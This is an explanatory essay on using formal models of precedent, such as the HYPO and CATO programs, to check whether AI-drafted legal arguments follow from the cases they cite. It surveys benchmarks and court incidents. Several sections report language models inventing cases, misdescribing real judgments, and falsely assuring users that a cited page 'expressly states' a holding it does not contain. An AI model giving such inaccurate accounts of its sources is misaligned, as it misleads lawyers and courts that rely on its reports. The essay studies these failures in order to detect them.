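# Formal models of precedent as a check on AI legal arguments

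## How lawyers argue from earlier cases, and what a citation check tests

Courts in common law countries, such as England and the United States, decide new disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts decided similar ones. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on old cases in their written arguments, reasoning that because an earlier court ruled for someone in their client's position, this court should do the same. For about four decades, researchers in law, logic and computer science have tried to work out exactly when such an argument succeeds. Their formal models of precedent describe each case as a set of legally relevant facts plus an outcome. The models then define, precisely enough for a computer to apply, which outcomes the old cases require in a new one.

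A language model can write a brief that cites only real cases and quotes them accurately, but still reasons incorrectly from those cases to its conclusion. Formal models of precedent might catch this kind of mistake, which would give them a new use.

### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court must or may follow. Most decisions never become precedents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, the parties to most cases agree about the law and disagree about what happened, and a ruling on what happened settles nothing for anyone else. Precedents come from cases in which the court had to resolve a dispute about the law itself.

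Under the doctrine of stare decisis ("standing by things decided"), a common law court often has to follow an earlier ruling even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong. A person, by contrast, can reconsider a decision she made last year if she comes to doubt it.

Whether a court must follow an earlier decision depends on which court made it. *Which Court is Binding?* (Painter and Mayer, 2017), a handout for law students, calls an authority binding if the court has to follow it and persuasive if the court is free not to. Higher courts generally bind lower courts within the same system. For example, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, a region that includes California, binds the federal trial courts in that region, but not federal courts elsewhere or California's own state courts. On questions of California law, federal courts must accept the California Supreme Court's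 reading.

A judge may have to follow a binding decision over a highly persuasive one. In *Willers v Joyce* (2016), a trial judge faced two conflicting rulings, one from the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, and a more recent one from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council. The Privy Council hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries and overseas territories. Although largely the same judges sit in both places, the UK Supreme Court held that judges in England and Wales must follow the House of Lords in such a conflict, because the Privy Council is not a UK court. The only exception is for appeals in which the Privy Council expressly directs English courts to treat its decision as their law.

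Only part of a binding judgment is itself binding. That part is the holding, or ratio decidendi, which is the proposition of law for which the case is authority. Remarks the judge made in passing are called obiter dicta, or dicta. Judges rarely mark off the holding, so later lawyers have to construct it from the whole judgment, and they can disagree about how wide it is. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the House of Lords held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The facts fit all three readings, so lawyers have to look to the court's reasoning to choose between them, and sometimes the reasoning doesn't settle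 the question.

A court that meets a binding precedent can either follow it, by applying the holding and reaching the same result, or distinguish it, by pointing to a difference between the two cases that makes the old outcome less fitting for the new one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court has ruled that someone who received trust property as a gift must return it if the trustee had no right to give it away. A later recipient got trust property the same way, but then relied on owning it, say by using it as security for a loan. A later court may let this second person keep the property, and its decision leaves the first ruling intact. Even a low court can distinguish a decision of the highest one, but only a court with the necessary power can overrule a decision, which means declaring that it is no longer law.

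Schafer (2018) gives law students three ways to argue around a binding case that goes against them. A procedural rule may remove the case's binding force (in most US federal circuits, unpublished opinions are only persuasive). The damaging language may be dicta. Or the facts may differ enough to distinguish the case, which Schafer considers the most important of the three.

One line of American cases illustrates all of these ideas. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the President from firing a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the President's power over executive officers in sweeping terms. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court distinguished *Myers*. It reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exercised "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power instead of executive power, so Congress could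 protect its commissioners from dismissal without cause. From 1988 onwards, the Court said in dicta that this description of the FTC no longer held. President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a trial court ordered her reinstatement and the appeals court refused to suspend the order, because both courts were bound by *Humphrey's* and not by the later dicta. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority found that the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its consistency with other cases, the workability of its rule and the extent to which people had relied on it all weighed against keeping it.

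### Four questions about a citation, and a fifth

Verma (2026) points out in *Is this Citation on Point?* that American lawyers have a professional duty to verify that the authorities they cite support their claims. A citation check is the routine way to do this. A full check involves answering four questions about each cited case.

A citation check can test whether the cited case exists. In 2023, a judge in New York penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Looking up the case in a database catches most fabricated citations.

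A citation check can test whether a quotation matches the judgment. Verma reproduces an error from a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a genuine case, with the correct volume and page. The filing included a purported quotation from the opinion about lawyers' duty to supervise compliance. The quotation resembles things the court said in that litigation, but it does not appear in the opinion.

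A citation check should test whether the case is still good law, because a later court may have overruled it or a legislature may have changed the rule it applied. In May 2026 a brief could cite *Humphrey's* as binding authority that Congress may protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. By July the same citation, with the same accurate quotations, could no longer serve that purpose. This problem is easy to overlook because the text of the old judgment does not change. It is also missing from Liu and colleagues' classification of citation errors in real filings, which covers invented cases, mismatched names, wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented content.

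One test is whether the case supports the stated proposition. Lawyers in a Pennsylvania defamation dispute cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must prove the precise content and origin of the offending statements. The case is real, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains no such ruling. Such errors are harder for both people and software to detect than invented cases, because the checker has to understand both the passage in the case and the sentence that relies on it.

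The four checks cover only the old case, or a sentence about it. A brief can pass all four before anyone has examined the step from the old case to the new one. That step raises a fifth question, which is whether the conclusion follows from the cases as claimed.

Slaughter and Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), were among several dismissed officials who went to court in 2025, and the courts in both cases had to decide what *Humphrey's* required. At that time, a citation to *Humphrey's* would have passed every test above in either case, because the ruling existed, was still good law, and did hold that Congress could protect FTC commissioners. A citation check would therefore have scored the two arguments the same. Slaughter sat on the FTC, the agency the 1935 ruling was about, so applying the ruling to her own case took only a short further step. Wilcox needed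 the ruling to extend to a different agency, which depended on how closely the NLRB resembled the FTC as the 1935 Court had described it. The appeals court thought *Humphrey's* protected her too. When the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement, it thought the government was likely to show that the NLRB exercises "considerable executive power".

The words "as claimed" also matter because lawyers make claims of different strengths about a precedent. A lawyer may write that a precedent requires judgment for her client, that it supports judgment for her client, or only that it leaves the court free to rule that way. The same case can justify the weakest of these claims but not the strongest. An AI-written brief that changes "supports" to "requires" misuses the precedent even if every quotation is accurate.

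Asking a language model whether the cited passage supports the conclusion is not enough to answer the fifth question, because the passage is about other people. No judgment from 1935 mentions Gwynne Wilcox, for example. Verma observes that legal arguments often proceed by analogy instead of direct entailment, and that two passages can discuss the same doctrine while supporting different propositions. Answering the question therefore takes some account of which similarities and differences count, and what happens when they favor opposite conclusions. Formal models of precedent are attempts to supply that account.

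### Faithful, sound and persuasive arguments

A legal argument can be good in at least three ways, so it helps to be clear about what passing such a test would mean.

A faithful argument describes its precedents correctly and relies on them only for what they support. A sound argument is faithful and is also right about everything else it depends on, including the facts of the new case and any binding decisions it omits. A persuasive argument convinces its readers.

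Suppose a lawyer writes that an earlier plaintiff won because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, that the defendant in the new case also signed one, and that the earlier case therefore supports her client. She has described the precedent accurately and claimed only that it supports her side. But the signature in the new case is forged, and the defendant never agreed to anything. Her argument is faithful to the precedent but unsound, and comparing it with the precedent will not reveal the forgery.

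A sound legal argument can fail to persuade. A man without a lawyer might cite the right decision, state the facts correctly and draw the right conclusion, but bury all of it in forty rambling pages, so that the judge loses track of the argument and rules against him.

With AI, people worry about the opposite failure, an argument that is persuasive but neither faithful nor sound. For example, a polished brief might convince a judge that courts always protect information covered by a nondisclosure agreement, when the case it cites held this only for one agreement on one set of facts. Verma notes that fluent legal text from language models makes people more likely to rely on it even when its claims lack support, so persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether an argument is faithful or sound.

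Soundness here means soundness in law, not justice or good policy. Common law courts must follow even mistaken precedents, so an argument from a bad decision can be sound in a court that has no power to overrule it. An unfaithful argument may also reach the correct result by luck, for instance when a case the lawyer never found supports the rule. Checking only whether the right side won would miss the flaw in that argument.

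### The running example

One invented dispute is enough to compare the models. It concerns trade secrets, which are valuable business information that the owner keeps confidential. The owner can sue someone who wrongly obtains or uses this information.

Researchers in this field describe such cases with factors, recurring fact patterns that each tend to favour one side. The standard list comes from CATO, a program that taught law students to argue from cases. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, reprint all 26 of its factors, which carry numbers from F1 to F27 with one number vacant. Five of them are needed here:

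- F1, disclosure-in-negotiations: the plaintiff told the defendant the information while they were negotiating. This favours the defendant.
- F4, agreed-not-to-disclose: the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement. This favours the plaintiff.
- F6, security-measures: the plaintiff took concrete steps to protect the information. This favours the plaintiff.
- F16, info-reverse-engineerable: someone could work the information out by studying the product. This favours the defendant, and it applies whether or not the defendant actually did so (CATO has a separate factor for that).
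- F21, knew-info-confidential: the defendant knew that the information was confidential. This favours the plaintiff.

In the precedent, a company has developed a manufacturing process that it hopes to license, and it keeps the plans locked away. During talks with another firm, which has signed a nondisclosure agreement, it explains the process. The talks fail, the other firm starts using the process, and the company sues and wins. The court gives the agreement, F4, as its reason. It makes no finding about whether the other firm knew the information was confidential, so F21 is not among the precedent's factors, even though one might expect anyone who signs such an agreement to know.

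Three new cases then come before a court that the precedent binds.

| | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | F4, F6 | F1 | Plaintiff won, because of F4 |
| Case A | F4, F6, F21 | F1 | Undecided |
| Case B | F4, F21 | F1 | Undecided |
| Case C | F4, F6 | F1, F16 | Undecided |

In each of them, the plaintiff's lawyer cites the earlier case correctly and makes the same argument: the earlier court ruled for the plaintiff because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, this defendant signed one too, so this court must rule for the plaintiff.

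The defendant in Case A has little to say in reply, since everything that helped the earlier plaintiff is present again, along with something extra. The defendant in Case B can point out that the earlier plaintiff guarded its plans and this one took no such measures. The plaintiff will answer that the court did not base its decision on security, and that this defendant knew the information was confidential. In Case C the plaintiff has everything the earlier plaintiff had, but the defendant can argue that anyone with the finished product and enough patience could have discovered the process, a point the earlier court never had to weigh.

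Before reading on, it is worth deciding which of the three cases, if any, the precedent settles.

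## Whether a cited case supports what it is cited for

### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

A language model that can search the web is less likely to invent a source, but it can still misreport the source it finds. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *HALLUHARD*. They questioned models over several turns, told them to cite a source for each factual claim, and used a second AI system to open the sources and compare them with the claims. On questions about scientific research, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or incorrect source from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of its claims that went beyond their source also fell, but only to 29.5%, and for GPT-5.2 it was still 51.6%.

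On legal questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims that failed in either way from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's share rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Models still invent cases, too. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up every case the models cited. With GPT-3.5, about 25% of citations matched no real case or carried the wrong case's name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. A database lookup exposes these errors, but it doesn't show whether a real case has been described falsely.

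Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery has met this problem at least twice. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), An, who was representing himself, filed a motion to make the company hand over evidence. Will wrote to the parties in April 2025 that some of his authorities "do not stand for the cited propositions". One of them, *Terramar*, concerned a motion to dismiss and had nothing to do with exchanging evidence. An also cited *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* for the rule that one side cannot suspend the exchange of evidence by itself, and quoted a sentence to that effect. *Deutsch* is a real case, but it is about a request to arrest someone for contempt of court, and Will could not find the quoted sentence in it or in any other case.

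The second matter involved a lawyer at an established firm. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Will was reviewing a magistrate's report in a dispute over the advancement of legal fees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that the cases were real, but *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) lists "fictitious citations" among the brief's faults, so some of them may not have been.

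The correction removed the quotation marks, which made the brief harder to check. A text search can show that a quoted sentence does not appear in a judgment, but someone has to read the judgment to decide whether an unquoted sentence describes it fairly.

The firm also had the usual safeguards in place. Brinsa reports that it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, that the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee, and that he had assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court ordered him to pay $2,500, but his clients still won the fee dispute.

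### Right case, wrong page

If people miss these errors, perhaps a language model can catch them. Verma ran the most direct test of this, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs. The test kept only citations that a writer had offered as direct support for a statement of law, and left out those that merely record a case's history or give background. Verma then corrupted real citations in three ways:

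- **Unrelated case.** The citation now points to a judgment from an entirely different document.
- **Neighbouring case.** The citation now points to another case that the same document cites nearby. This was possible only for the court opinions, because the collection of briefs did not include the preceding paragraphs.
- **Wrong page.** The citation still names the right case, but the page number has changed, for example from 105 to 112.

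The model received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole judgment if the citation named no page. It had to answer whether the citation supported the statement and give a reason. Verma tested fourteen configurations, made up of thirteen models, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Four of them give a fair picture of the range:

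| | Unrelated case caught (opinions) | Neighbouring case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | False alarms (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
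| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

Across all fourteen configurations, the models caught 93 to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% of those in briefs. They rejected 4 to 44% of the valid citations in opinions and 5 to 52% of those in briefs. No model caught a high share of the wrong pages while rejecting few valid citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions but rejected about a third of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few valid citations but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages.

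Verma suggests that the models did better on briefs because briefs make narrower statements, so a wrong page contradicts them more obviously. Verma did not test this explanation.

For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave an assurance that the cited page "expressly states" something it doesn't, so a lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to open the page. For example, one court had cited a securities case, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, for the point that statements "must be analyzed in context". The supporting passage is on page 364. Verma changed the page number to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, explaining that the case "explicitly says" courts must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context. Page 371 contains no such statement. Verma concludes that models treat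 topical overlap as support. A page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute, and often the same statute, and the models tend not to check further.

Memory may explain some of this. In another example, the citation was to the wrong page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, and GPT-5 reported that the page stated the court's holding that age must be the "but-for" cause of an employer's decision. The court did hold this, but the holding isn't on the page the model was given. GPT-5 probably answered from what it had learned about this well-known case during training.

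This also limits what the wrong-page test can show about cases like Will's. If a brief cites page 371 for something on page 364, the case still supports the statement, and only the page number needs correcting. A new page number can't fix a citation to *Terramar* for a rule that *Terramar* doesn't contain. Verma acknowledges that the corruptions do not mirror the errors in real AI drafts. The corruptions test whether a model checks the text in front of it, which it would also need to do to catch a real misdescription.

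An ordinary text search could have caught many of the errors GPT-5 missed in paragraphs that quoted the cited case, because the quotation was absent from the page in 92% of them. Verma tried instructing the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, not to accept a page just because its topic fits, and not to report that a page "expressly states" something without locating it. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages in opinions, up from 59.8%, but its false alarm rate rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. The other models showed the same trade-off, so the instructions seem to have made the models more likely to flag citations in general, including correct ones.

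The labels are somewhat noisy. Three legal analysts judged a sample of 23 citations from each collection without seeing the labels, and agreed with them 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A changed page number sometimes points to a page that also supports the statement. If a model accepts such a citation, the test scores it as a miss, so the true catch rates may be a little higher than reported.

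An appendix covers a subtler substitution, which replaces the cited case with one that the original judgment had distinguished or criticised. Verma suggests that these errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages. The catch rates, which ran from about 68 to 100%, don't support this, but each set had fewer than 40 examples, so neither conclusion is secure.

### What the flags are worth in a forty-citation brief

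The usefulness of a check with a catch rate near 60% and a false alarm rate of 13% depends on how many citations in the brief are bad.

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and 2 of them are unsupported. A checker with the rates of GPT-5.4 on court opinions will flag, on average, 2 × 0.598 ≈ 1.2 of the unsupported citations. It will also flag 38 × 0.131 ≈ 5.0 of the supported ones. The lawyer gets about six warnings, of which roughly one in five is real. In general, if *p* is the share of citations that are unsupported, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of warnings that are real is

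*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 19%. False alarms outnumber real ones because good citations are nineteen times as common as bad ones.

Switching to another checker would still leave more false warnings than real ones. Verma's stricter instructions would give 1.5 real warnings and 7.4 false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would give only 1.6 false warnings, but it would catch only 0.7 of the 2 errors. GPT-5.4's rates on briefs, which may suit this example better, would give 1.6 real warnings and 5.5 false ones. Real warnings would outnumber false ones in a much worse brief. If 10 of the 40 citations were unsupported, GPT-5.4 at its court-opinion rates would flag 6 of them, along with 4 good ones.

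Reading six pages is still a lot less work than reading forty. The greater danger is in the citations the checker doesn't flag. If its misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one of the two bad citations and a 16% chance that it misses both. A lawyer who treats a clean result as permission to file will often file a brief that contains an error.

These numbers may be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, Verma assumed that the original citations were all valid, but lawyers and judges made citation errors long before AI. Liu and colleagues found more than ten in briefs from before 2022, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. Second, newer models have replaced the ones Verma tested, and they may raise fewer false alarms. If the false alarm rate were 2% and the catch rate stayed the same, the same brief would produce 1.2 real warnings and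 0.8 false ones.

### Why other tests give such different scores

Published scores for how well AI can check citations range from 7 to 97 out of 100. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) reports some of the lowest, and *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) some of the highest. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) falls in between, as does a benchmark by Liu and colleagues that consists mostly of excerpts from real briefs with injected errors. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models were given and what they had to do.

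| Test | What the model had to work with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Its own memory | Name the cases a court cited | No model above 7 out of 100 |
| Putta and colleagues | Its own memory, or web search | Label everyday claims about US Supreme Court law | 60.0% correct from memory, 57.4% with search |
| Liu and colleagues | A free case database and web search | Find the errors in an excerpt | GPT-5 caught 84.4%; 40.8% of its flags were right |
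| Verma | The cited page | Reject a page that does not support the statement | 37 to 61% caught in opinions |
| Demir and Canbaz | The full judgment | Label a claim as supported, refuted or not found | Six of seven models at least 90% correct |

The score of 7 comes from a test of recall. Chen and colleagues described a legal problem from a real opinion and asked 21 models to list the cases the court had relied on, with exact volume and page numbers and without looking anything up. Models got no credit for relevant cases the court had not cited. The result is a good reason not to let a model supply citations from memory, but the test did not measure whether a model can check a judgment it is given to read.

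The same benchmark includes verification tasks, where scores range from about 40 to 96 and are hard to interpret. On the task of deciding whether a named case is the right authority, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 and Mistral-7B, also small, scored 96.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4. Small models surely don't know more case law than large ones, so the scores may partly reflect how a model tends to answer.

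To build CaseFacts, Putta and colleagues used AI to write 6,294 claims in ordinary language from expert summaries of Supreme Court cases, and labelled each as supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o labelled 60.0% of the 500 test claims correctly, but 280 of them are labelled "supported", so a program that always gave that answer would score 56%. GPT-4o was also poor at naming the cases behind its answers, and web search made it slightly worse, partly because the search returned loosely related cases.

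The most important contrast is between Verma's results and those of Demir and Canbaz, since both tests gave the model the relevant text. Demir and Canbaz took 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and used a language model to write short descriptions of them, of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. They then produced false versions. Some contradict the judgment, for instance by changing "affirmed" to "reversed" or by attributing a dissenting judge's view to the majority. Others add something the judgment never mentions, such as an argument the court supposedly declined to address. Seven models read the full judgment and labelled 3,396 of these claims. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 97% right.

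Half of the claims in this test contradict the judgment. These are relatively easy to reject because the model can find the sentence that proves them false, which it can't do when support is simply missing. The models accepted 15.4% of the claims with missing support as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Much of the first figure comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3, which accepted 48.8% of the claims with missing support. The other six models averaged about 10%.

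A wrong page is also a case of missing support, so Verma's results are best compared with Demir and Canbaz's figures for missing support. The models in Demir and Canbaz's test declined to accept about 85% of such claims, while Verma's models caught at most 61% of wrong pages in opinions. Memory could explain part of the remaining gap. In Verma's test, the right case usually did support the statement, but on another page, so a model that remembered the case would be more likely to accept the citation. The New York decisions date from 2024 and 2025, and the false claims about them were new, so memory had less influence.

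Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that models often relied on general legal knowledge instead of the judgment. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The judgment gives only the section number of the traffic law that the defendant broke, and the claim puts that section's prohibition in plain English. Most models accepted the claim. The benchmark counts this as an error because the words are not in the judgment, but many lawyers would call the description accurate. So tests disagree partly about whether the judgment must contain a statement to support it, or whether a reader may combine the judgment with other law.

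Liu and colleagues' test is closer to a law clerk's job because the model has to find the cases first. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search databases, open judgments and record what it had verified. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with these tools, up from 58.2% without them. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

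This last result looks like Verma's but has a different cause. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the judgments the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Missing data also caused false alarms. Of the 132 valid citations absent from CourtListener, a free database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds.

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was more careful. It caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. But about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error. If only one in twenty did, as in the forty-citation brief, roughly a third of its flags would be right with the same performance, assuming each flag concerns one citation.

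Together, the tests suggest that a current model given the full judgment will catch most outright contradictions and a smaller majority of claims that the judgment doesn't address. It performs worse when it has to find the judgment itself, and much worse still when it relies on memory.

### Cases that a later court has overruled

A checker that reads only the text of *Humphrey's Executor* will approve a citation to it, and so will a model trained before the Supreme Court overruled the case in June 2026. To catch the problem, the checker needs to find the later decision and determine how it affected the earlier one.

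The older tests covered only a small part of this. In the overruling task of *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision (median length about 17,600 words) and asked which case or cases it overruled.

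Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. Some answers named only one of several overruled cases. One answer about *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which overruled two earlier decisions, left out *Booth v. Maryland*. Others named a case that the opinion merely discussed or never mentioned. GPT-5 was right for 82.5% of the decisions since 1954 but only 35.3% of those before 1882.

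When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether the later one had overruled the earlier, GPT-5's accuracy improved only to 75.4%, and it wrongly answered "no" for 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 42.4%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were always right when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but that question can be answered from the dates alone.

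These figures measure missed overrulings but give very little information about falsely reported ones. The correct answer to the yes-or-no question was always yes, so a program could have scored 100% by answering yes every time without reading the opinions. Zhang and colleagues also left out cases that a later court had only distinguished, limited or criticised. A practical checker has to separate these from overruled cases, because a lawyer can still rely on a precedent that another court has distinguished.

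The test also skips a step by giving the model the overruling decision. In practice, someone has to find it among all the later decisions that mention the cited case. Commercial legal databases track which cases have been overruled, but CourtListener does not, as Liu and colleagues point out. A checker that relies on free sources may therefore have to search the later cases itself.

### An argument that passes every check

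Suppose a checker has none of these weaknesses. It has every judgment with its page numbers, records which ones later courts have overruled, and never counts a shared topic as support. A lawyer gives it a brief that relies on the trade-secret precedent from the previous section, in which the plaintiff won because of the nondisclosure agreement.

This lawyer's client, the defendant, learned a company's process during negotiations and knew it was confidential, but never signed anything. The company had kept its plans locked away. The lawyer writes that the earlier court ruled for the plaintiff and gave the nondisclosure agreement as its reason. She concludes that the current court must rule for her client because her client signed no such agreement.

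The checker approves every citation. The case exists and is still good law, her quotations are exact, and the pages she cites support both statements about it. What she says about her client is also true. But her conclusion doesn't follow, because the earlier court decided only that a plaintiff with an agreement should win on those facts, not that a plaintiff without one should lose. This plaintiff protected its plans, and the defendant knew they were confidential. The precedent doesn't prevent a court from ruling for the plaintiff on those grounds.

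The checker could go further and test whether the earlier judgment supports the conclusion itself. If it requires the judgment to contain the conclusion, it will reject both her argument and the plaintiff's much stronger one in Case A. If it accepts any conclusion that relies on an accurate account of the precedent, it will approve both, so neither version of the test separates the two arguments.

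## Factors and distinctions in the HYPO and CATO programs

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, cited a precedent only on behalf of the side that had won it. It could not have produced the argument of the lawyer whose client never signed an agreement, because she relied on a case that a plaintiff had won. To support her client, HYPO would have needed a case that a defendant had won.

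HYPO and its successor CATO, which Ashley developed with Vincent Aleven in the 1990s, divided arguing from cases into a few moves, each with conditions that a computer could test. Both programs generated arguments, but the same conditions can be used to check whether someone else, including an AI, has made a move properly.

### Dimensions

Before a program can compare two cases, someone has to decide what counts as a similarity, and everyday resemblance is a poor guide. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, describes a line of American cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn were all relevantly similar to a car because each was dangerous without looking dangerous.

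HYPO compared cases along dimensions, which are legally relevant features that come in degrees, with one end favouring the plaintiff and the other the defendant. It covered American trade secret law with 13 dimensions and 33 cases. One dimension was the number of people to whom the plaintiff had voluntarily disclosed the secret. Another, security measures, had eight positions, from minimal measures up to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Some of the others barely fit the definition of a dimension. A plaintiff either disclosed the information in negotiations or didn't, and a bribe helps the plaintiff's case, but the absence of a bribe favours neither side.

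Bench-Capon gives two reasons why it would not have worked for HYPO to fit a statistical boundary between the cases plaintiffs won and the cases they lost. Lawyers don't argue that way, and with only four or five dimensions applying to a typical case, the method would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases instead of 33.

HYPO had dimensions for three of the factors in the running example: the nondisclosure agreement (F4), the security measures (F6) and the disclosure in negotiations (F1). It had none for reverse engineering (F16) or for the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21). If the plaintiffs' security was equally good, HYPO would have described Case A and Case C exactly as it described the precedent. It would therefore have produced no reply for the defendant in Case C, although there was an obvious one in law. Any checker that works from a fixed list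 of features can likewise miss legally important differences that are not on its list.

### Citing, replying and rebutting

HYPO ranked precedents by the dimensions they shared with the new case. One precedent was more "on point" than another only if it shared every dimension the other shared, plus at least one more. Bench-Capon illustrates this with *USM Corp v Marson Fastener Corp*. *Space Aero v Darling* shared three dimensions with that case, and *Automated Systems* shared two. Neither precedent outranked the other, because *Space Aero* did not share both of the dimensions that *Automated Systems* shared.

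The program then produced a three-step argument. In the first step, HYPO could cite *Space Aero* for USM, because it was the only one of the three top-ranked precedents that a plaintiff had won. In the second, the defendant could distinguish *Space Aero*, since USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and the earlier plaintiff had not. The defendant could also cite *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, both of which defendants had won. In the third, the plaintiff could distinguish the defendant's cases, stress where its own position was stronger than an earlier winner's, or show that a weakness did not rule out winning by citing a plaintiff who had won despite an equally serious one.

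If a dimension for reverse engineering were added, the plaintiff in Case C would cite the precedent and list what the two cases share: the agreement, the security measures and the disclosure in negotiations. The disclosure is listed even though it favours the defendant, because the earlier plaintiff won despite it. The defendant would reply that, as far as the court found, nobody could have reverse-engineered the earlier product.

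Suppose, for this exchange only, that the defendant also finds a second precedent, in which the defendant won and which has all the factors in Case C, including reverse engineering (F16). This precedent is more on point than the plaintiff's precedent because it shares F16 with Case C as well as every factor that the plaintiff's precedent shares. But the plaintiff in the second precedent had also described the process to several outsiders (F10). In the third step, the plaintiff in Case C points out that they have told no outsiders.

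These steps translate fairly directly into requirements for an AI's legal argument. The argument should cite as support only cases that its own side won, and claim as similarities only features that both cases have. If the case base contains a contrary precedent that ranks as more on point, an argument that omits it is incomplete, even if its citations are accurate. When an AI writes that courts have excused a weakness before, it should cite a case in which the plaintiff had that weakness and still won.

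The ranking measures a precedent's relevance but is a poor guide to its strength, because it depends only on the factors that two cases share. The running precedent shares F1, F4 and F6 with both Case A and Case C, so it ranks equally high for both, even though Case C has an extra factor that helps the defendant.

### Hypothetical cases

HYPO is named after the hypothetical cases that lawyers and judges invent to test an argument. Suppose plaintiffs have won after telling their secret to 5 outsiders and lost after telling 500, and a new plaintiff told 50. The program could move the new case along that dimension by changing the number to 20 or 200, to test which side should win. It could also add or remove a dimension, for instance to test whether a promise of secrecy from all 50 people would change the result. These variations help locate the line between the two outcomes. Bench-Capon thinks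 the finished program used hypotheticals less than one might have hoped.

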